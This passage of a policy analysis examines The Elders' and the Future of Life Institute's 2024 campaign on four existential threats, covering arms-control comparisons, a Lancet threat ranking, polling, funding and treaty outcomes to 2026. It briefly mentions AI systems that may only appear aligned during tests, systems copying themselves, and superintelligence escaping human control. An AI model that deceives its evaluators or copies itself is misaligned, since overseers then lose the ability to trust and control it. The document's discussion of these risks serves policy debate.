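Counting finished weapons works for nuclear arms control but poorly for AI, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit set one year may miss dangerous systems a few years later. Above all, an inspector can judge roughly how much destruction warheads can cause by counting them, but cannot tell how a model will behave by counting the chips used to train it. Chatonsky points out that researchers cannot reliably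 tell whether a system shares its users' intentions or only appears to during tests.

Carbon emissions are almost the reverse case. Verification is comparatively easy, because companies and customs offices already record most of the coal, oil and gas burned. But the sources include more than a billion vehicles, power stations, farms and steelworks, and no government could ban them overnight. Arms control is of some help as a model for limiting extraction, because there are fewer mines and wells to monitor. Otherwise countries need cheap substitutes, finance for poorer states and targets that tighten over time, which have little in common with arms control.

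Cheating also has different consequences. If one medium-sized country breaks its promise on emissions, the world warms slightly more and the agreement can survive. But one hidden nuclear arsenal could upset the strategic balance, and those who fear advanced AI think one secret project might do the same. If they are right, an AI treaty would need checks at least as strict as those for nuclear weapons, applied to a technology as commercially valuable as fossil fuel, a combination no existing agreement has had to manage.

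Time is another difficulty. Bertrand Russell read out his and Albert Einstein's warning about the hydrogen bomb in 1955, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed thirteen years later.

### Are the four threats of one order?

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment that allows a rougher but broader comparison. Christopher Murray, who directs a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, led the three-year project. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, they had planned to present it at the Munich Security Conference, the occasion The Elders and FLI chose for their letter. They launched it in Berlin instead.

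The commission named 17 catastrophic threats to health and put them in two tiers. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that only two have "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to create biological weapons. Climate change and natural pandemics are in the lower tier of 15, alongside threats such as obesity, smoking, air pollution and poor education. By this ranking, the letter's four threats are not equally severe.

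The commission did not measure the tiers the same way, though. For the lower one, it compared the best and worst plausible futures from 2025 to 2100 and measured the gap in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. To qualify, a threat needed a gap of at least 1 billion DALYs, about twice the toll of COVID-19. Obesity had the largest gap, at 23.1 billion.

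The commission used forecasts for extinction because there is no track record to model. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces these forecasts to a 2022 tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters gave a 0.4 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3 per cent. These figures cover extinction from AI in general, not just malicious use, and they predate most of the recent progress in AI. Anderson contrasts them with the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and in September 2026 put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. That is one person's estimate, but the gap between the figures shows how little agreement there is.

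A rough calculation allows the two tiers to be compared. If AI killed all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and each lost 40 years of life, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion, barely enough for the lower tier. The specialists' 3 per cent gives 9.6 billion, less than half the figure for obesity. The expected loss from extinction far exceeds the other harms only if one accepts much higher odds or also counts the people who would never be born. The letter's appeal to future generations suggests counting them, and doing so gives a strong reason to rank nuclear war and AI above the other two threats.

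Climate change might also become an extinction risk over a longer period. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) treats it as one for later centuries, although this is a newsletter writer's reading of the assessment.

The ranking depends on definitions too. Kanem called the commission's idea of a threat "deliberately inclusive", since it covers the largest causes of future ill health that policy can still change. The letter's four threats belong together in The Elders' sense of "existential", which includes climate change and pandemics but not obesity. A reader who takes the word to mean extinction will overestimate some of the four threats.

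The commission's work supports the joint framing in one respect. The commission stresses that the threats are interconnected, a word that appears in The Elders' strategy but not in the letter. Malicious AI is in the top tier partly because someone might use it to start a pandemic, and nuclear war is there partly because of the famine that would follow. Preparing hospitals and laboratories for a natural outbreak would also help against an engineered one, whatever tier each belongs to. The commission therefore recommended health systems ready for many kinds of threat, more investment in innovation, and a permanent monitor to track all 17 dangers.

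## What the campaign did and where its four requests stand, 2024 to 2026

The letter opened a year-long campaign. The Elders spent more on the campaign in 2024 than on any of their four programmes, and built it around the Summit of the Future, the United Nations meeting in New York that September.

### Films, an event and a Call to Action

On 4 September 2024 The Elders and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched four films of about three minutes each, one on each threat. In them, outside experts tell leaders what to do. *Long-view leadership*, The Elders' web page for the campaign, has biographies of the speakers: Brianna Fruean, a climate activist from Samoa; Olamide Samuel, a nuclear policy researcher; Raj Panjabi, who had led work on pandemics at the White House; and, on AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technologist Kate Kallot.

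The films were more specific than the letter. The Elders' *Long-View Leadership Digital Partner Pack* (2024), a kit of ready-written posts for sympathetic groups, lists the films' main points. The climate film calls fossil fuels, which the letter does not mention, the "elephant in the room". Panjabi's film calls for presidents and prime ministers to take charge of preparing for pandemics, and for billions of dollars over several years. Samuel's calls on leaders to use the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear state has joined. The AI film calls on legislators to set red lines, such as systems copying themselves or advising terrorists on weapons, and to make developers prove that their systems do not cross them. The letter did not suggest putting this burden of proof on companies.

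The main event took place in New York on 20 September, two days before the Summit opened. About 200 diplomats, UN officials, journalists, philanthropists and others attended, according to The Elders' *Annual Review 2024*. Mary Robinson opened the event, and Max Tegmark gave a keynote on existential risks, mainly nuclear weapons and AI. Helen Clark and Juan Manuel Santos then spoke about how the climate crisis and pandemics affect each other, a kind of link the letter had left out. Afterwards, older and younger speakers discussed nuclear disarmament and AI governance with each other.

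At the end The Elders presented their *Intergenerational Call to Action* (2024), which all twelve of them had written with eight others. The eight were mostly young specialists or activists, and included Samuel and Emilia Javorsky of FLI, whose affiliation the list of names omits. Together they asked governments to stop financing fossil fuels, to treat nuclear weapons as a danger, not a deterrent, and to bring young people into disarmament talks. On AI, they wanted every state to have the means to build its own systems, and wanted developers to put solving problems such as poverty ahead of profit. These demands are firmer than the letter's, but they also lack deadlines and sums of money.

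### The poll

The Call rests heavily on a poll that The Elders had commissioned from Portland, a communications consultancy. In August 2024 Portland surveyed 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, according to The Elders' *Existential threats*, a summary of the results. (The figures for the five countries, each a little over 2,000, add up to only 10,452.)

| Threat | How respondents saw it | What they wanted | Other findings |
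| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 76% agreed it was a significant threat (62% in the United States) | 74% wanted more ambition from their government | 64% thought a solution achievable |
| Pandemics | 71% saw a significant threat | 77% supported an international treaty | 68% thought the lessons of COVID-19 had prepared the world |
| Nuclear weapons | 58% saw them as a source of insecurity | 69% supported total disarmament (62% in the United States, 66% in India) | Wider access to the weapons was a top concern |
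| AI | 60% saw a significant threat | 65% supported more international governance | 29% knew little or nothing about the risks; 81% worried about lost jobs and 80% about cyberattacks |

These figures do not show how respondents ranked the four threats. Someone can call all of them significant, and the published question on nuclear weapons was about insecurity instead. A person may think that nuclear weapons make their own country safer and still fear a nuclear war. The Elders nevertheless write that respondents ranked pandemics below nuclear risks. If that is right, it must be based on another question.

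The Call words these findings more strongly. It describes the 76 per cent who saw climate change as a significant threat as agreeing that it is "our greatest threat", and later "the most critical issue facing our world". It says the 65 per cent who supported increased international governance of AI support "strong" governance. Portland may have asked additional questions that would justify the new wording, but the identical percentages make careless paraphrase more likely.

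The Call also leaves out that two-thirds of respondents believed COVID-19 had taught the world enough to be ready for another pandemic. This result fits the campaign worst, because The Elders were telling people that the world was "woefully underprepared". The Call does mention "public complacency", and this figure would have been good evidence of it.

The poll found broad support for international action in five large and very different countries. It had no respondents from China, Russia or Europe, so it cannot support claims about what "people around the globe" think, such as the one the Call makes about AI. The published results don't cover whether people would accept higher taxes or higher energy prices in exchange for such action.

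### Who paid

The campaign cost £1.096 million, 28 per cent of the £3.863 million that The Elders spent in 2024. Their pandemic and nuclear programmes together cost less. The campaign's direct costs were £617,000, and the other £479,000 was its share of general costs such as the office and management.

Donors had given £554,000 specifically for the campaign, and The Elders paid the rest from their general funds. Nearly all of the donors' share probably came from three grants: the $294,160 from FLI, the $150,000 from the Packard Foundation, and $258,871 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for March 2024 to March 2025, recorded in its *Leadership on Existential Threats*.

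Together they total $703,031, or about £550,000 at the average exchange rate for 2024. This is an inference, because The Elders' accounts do not show which donor gave which amount, but the figures fit closely. The Elders had also carried £118,000 over from 2023 for later work, almost exactly what Packard's grant was worth at the time.

FLI was therefore a funder as well as a partner, and on these figures it paid about a fifth of the full cost. The money seems to have reached The Elders through an intermediary. Grantable, a website that compiles American tax filings, lists a $2.47 million grant from FLI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including The Elders'.

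Templeton had been involved for longer, having helped pay for the 2023 strategy. It described the four threats as "interconnected", a word the letter dropped. It funded the campaign to show that there was hope of dealing with the threats.

The Elders treated the campaign as a one-year project and planned to carry part of its work into their four existing programmes in 2025.

### The partners after 2024

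In 2023, The Elders' board doubted that AI was a subject for the group. It changed its mind in October 2025, after a strategy review that included a meeting with outside experts in Morocco. The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) calls a new AI programme the biggest decision of the strategy review. The board reasoned that AI fitted The Elders' focus on existential threats and that they had already done some work on it. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the work, according to The Elders' declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, which five of them signed with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other specialists.

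On 21 September 2026 The Elders (2026) published a set of AI principles for leaders. They wrote that governments had failed to protect people from the "existential and other threats" of AI, and that a few companies in two countries were shaping the technology with too little oversight. They asked the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards. They also asked leaders to break up excessive concentrations of power and reject weapons that select their own targets. They left out the letter's caveat that nobody yet knew how significant AI's risks would be, but now asked leaders to be honest about what even the makers of AI do not know.

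FLI had meanwhile taken a harder line. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's index of open letters dates the statement 22 September 2025, but FLI released it a month later, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By FLI's later count, more than 134,000 people have signed it, about fifty times as many as signed the letter with The Elders.

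FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names only one member of The Elders, Robinson. FLI's website now dates the announcement March 2026. Robinson argued that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity" and that people should choose "human-centred AI" instead. Richard Branson, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yuval Noah Harari, who had all signed the 2024 letter, also signed the call for a prohibition.

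The Elders as a group have not gone as far as Robinson. In their principles, they say the goal of cooperation is "not to slow progress" but to make AI safe and beneficial for everyone. FLI also denies wanting to slow AI down, and says it favours controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. Governments could ban superintelligence and still encourage these tools if the two need different research. But if both come from making the same general systems more capable, a ban would eventually have to halt much of the industry's main work.

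The two positions also differ in how disagreement would affect development. FLI's proposal would bar companies from building superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, so the ban would last as long as scientists disagreed. The Elders would have governments negotiate standards while development continues, so disagreement would favour the companies. A person could support both positions, because governments could include FLI's ban in The Elders' standards.

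The Elders and FLI have also tended to worry about different dangers. The Elders' examples of existential threats from AI are nuclear and biological weapons made with its help, which are cases of misuse. FLI is more concerned that nobody could control a superintelligent system. The gap has narrowed, because the first of The Elders' principles includes the rule that AI must never control humans.

FLI has not published another open letter on the four threats. Its next open letter after the superintelligence statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, was also about AI alone. In February 2026, FLI began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

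### Climate finance

Governments had set the timetable for three of the four requests before the letter was signed. They had agreed in 2015 to adopt a new climate finance goal by 2025, begun negotiating a pandemic treaty in 2022, and were preparing an agreement on digital technology for the Summit of the Future. Progress on any of these is therefore poor evidence that the letter had an effect.

The first request was for agreement on how to finance the move to clean energy. At COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, governments decided that richer countries should take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, up from the previous goal of $100 billion. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to work towards $1.3 trillion a year, which is closer to what developing countries had asked for. No country has a fixed share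 of the $300 billion, and nobody is bound to provide the $1.3 trillion. Alistair Fernie, The Elders' chief executive, called the result disappointing.

Countries still disagreed about fossil fuels and climate finance at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The summit ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without the political agreement that its Turkish and Australian leaders had proposed. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Delegates also failed to decide on a $120 billion target for adapting to the effects of climate change.

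In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and report that many of those countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. The two accounts divide the blame differently but agree that the text offered little money.

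The conference's leaders instead stressed that countries had agreed on 36 other items, including climate finance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Chatterjee and Kung list decisions on a finance work programme and on aligning investment with climate goals, and call the results weak.

More happened outside the negotiations, where about 80 countries signed up to a global target for electricity to provide 35 per cent of the energy that consumers use by 2035. The Elders had already welcomed voluntary groups of this kind after COP30 in Brazil, as a way forward when unanimity proved impossible. Brundtland (2026) praised two more in *The climate crisis will not wait for the world’s geopolitics to improve*, and wrote that climate finance "moves far slower than the pace of the climate crisis". Voluntary groups can plan a move away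 from coal without waiting for oil exporters, but they cannot oblige a rich country outside the group to pay for it.

### Nuclear arms control

The signatories had asked governments to relaunch nuclear arms control talks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits.

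New START's terms allowed no further extension. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in decades. President Trump said that day that he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty. The request on nuclear arms was the only one of the four for which governments had no timetable, and leaders would have had to start the process themselves.

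The Elders' own nuclear work in 2024 mostly concerned Iran. Robinson and Santos met its new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, in New York and urged nuclear restraint. Any goodwill from the meeting had no lasting effect, and nine months later Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

The Elders can claim a smaller success. At the request of Ireland and New Zealand, Ban Ki-moon publicly supported a UN resolution to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN had last reviewed in the 1980s. The resolution passed a General Assembly committee by 144 votes to 3, with Britain and France among the opponents. The Elders report that fewer countries abstained than expected, and that some observers attributed this to publicity Ban had helped to spread. This is weak evidence of his influence, and the resolution would have passed easily without him. The panel may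 improve governments' knowledge of nuclear war, but it is not a forum for arms control.

### The pandemic agreement

The request for an equitable pandemic treaty has come closest to success. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), missed its first deadline for the treaty in May 2024. Gro Harlem Brundtland then called on heads of government to step in. The Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States took no part, because Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO in January.

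The agreement is not yet in force. Negotiators left the hardest subject to an annex, which they were supposed to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

The annex covers the exchange of virus samples and genetic sequences for a share of the resulting products. Laboratories need samples and sequences of a new virus quickly to develop vaccines. Poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, fear that they will provide these and then wait longest for the products, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. Under the agreement, manufacturers who join the system would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The annex has to settle which firms must join, what they owe outside an emergency and how the terms will be enforced.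 Without the annex, the treaty contains little of the equity that the signatories asked for.

The Elders had also wanted to remove barriers that keep regions from making their own vaccines. The agreement encourages companies to share technology, but only on terms that both sides accept, so a company can refuse. The Elders' best-documented influence concerns a World Trade Organization review of its rules on patents and other intellectual property. In 2024 three of them supported Colombia's proposal for the review. The organisation agreed to it, with patents on the agenda for 2026, and Colombia's government wrote to thank them for their help, though the proposal was its own.

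### AI at the United Nations

The signatories had asked governments only to start building global governance of AI, and governments have started. At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, they adopted the Global Digital Compact, promising a scientific panel on AI and regular discussions of how to govern it. The Elders responded the next month by supporting a "connecting role" for the UN among the bodies that deal with AI, which was much less than the treaty and safety agency they had sought in Seoul in 2023.

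The General Assembly set up the panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither can make rules. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without recommending particular policies, and the Dialogue is a place for governments and others to talk. The World Academy of Art and Science, an international network of scholars, points out that the permanent members of the Security Council can still block initiatives. The United States has shown little interest in going further. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A year later The Elders were asking the US government to open negotiations with China.
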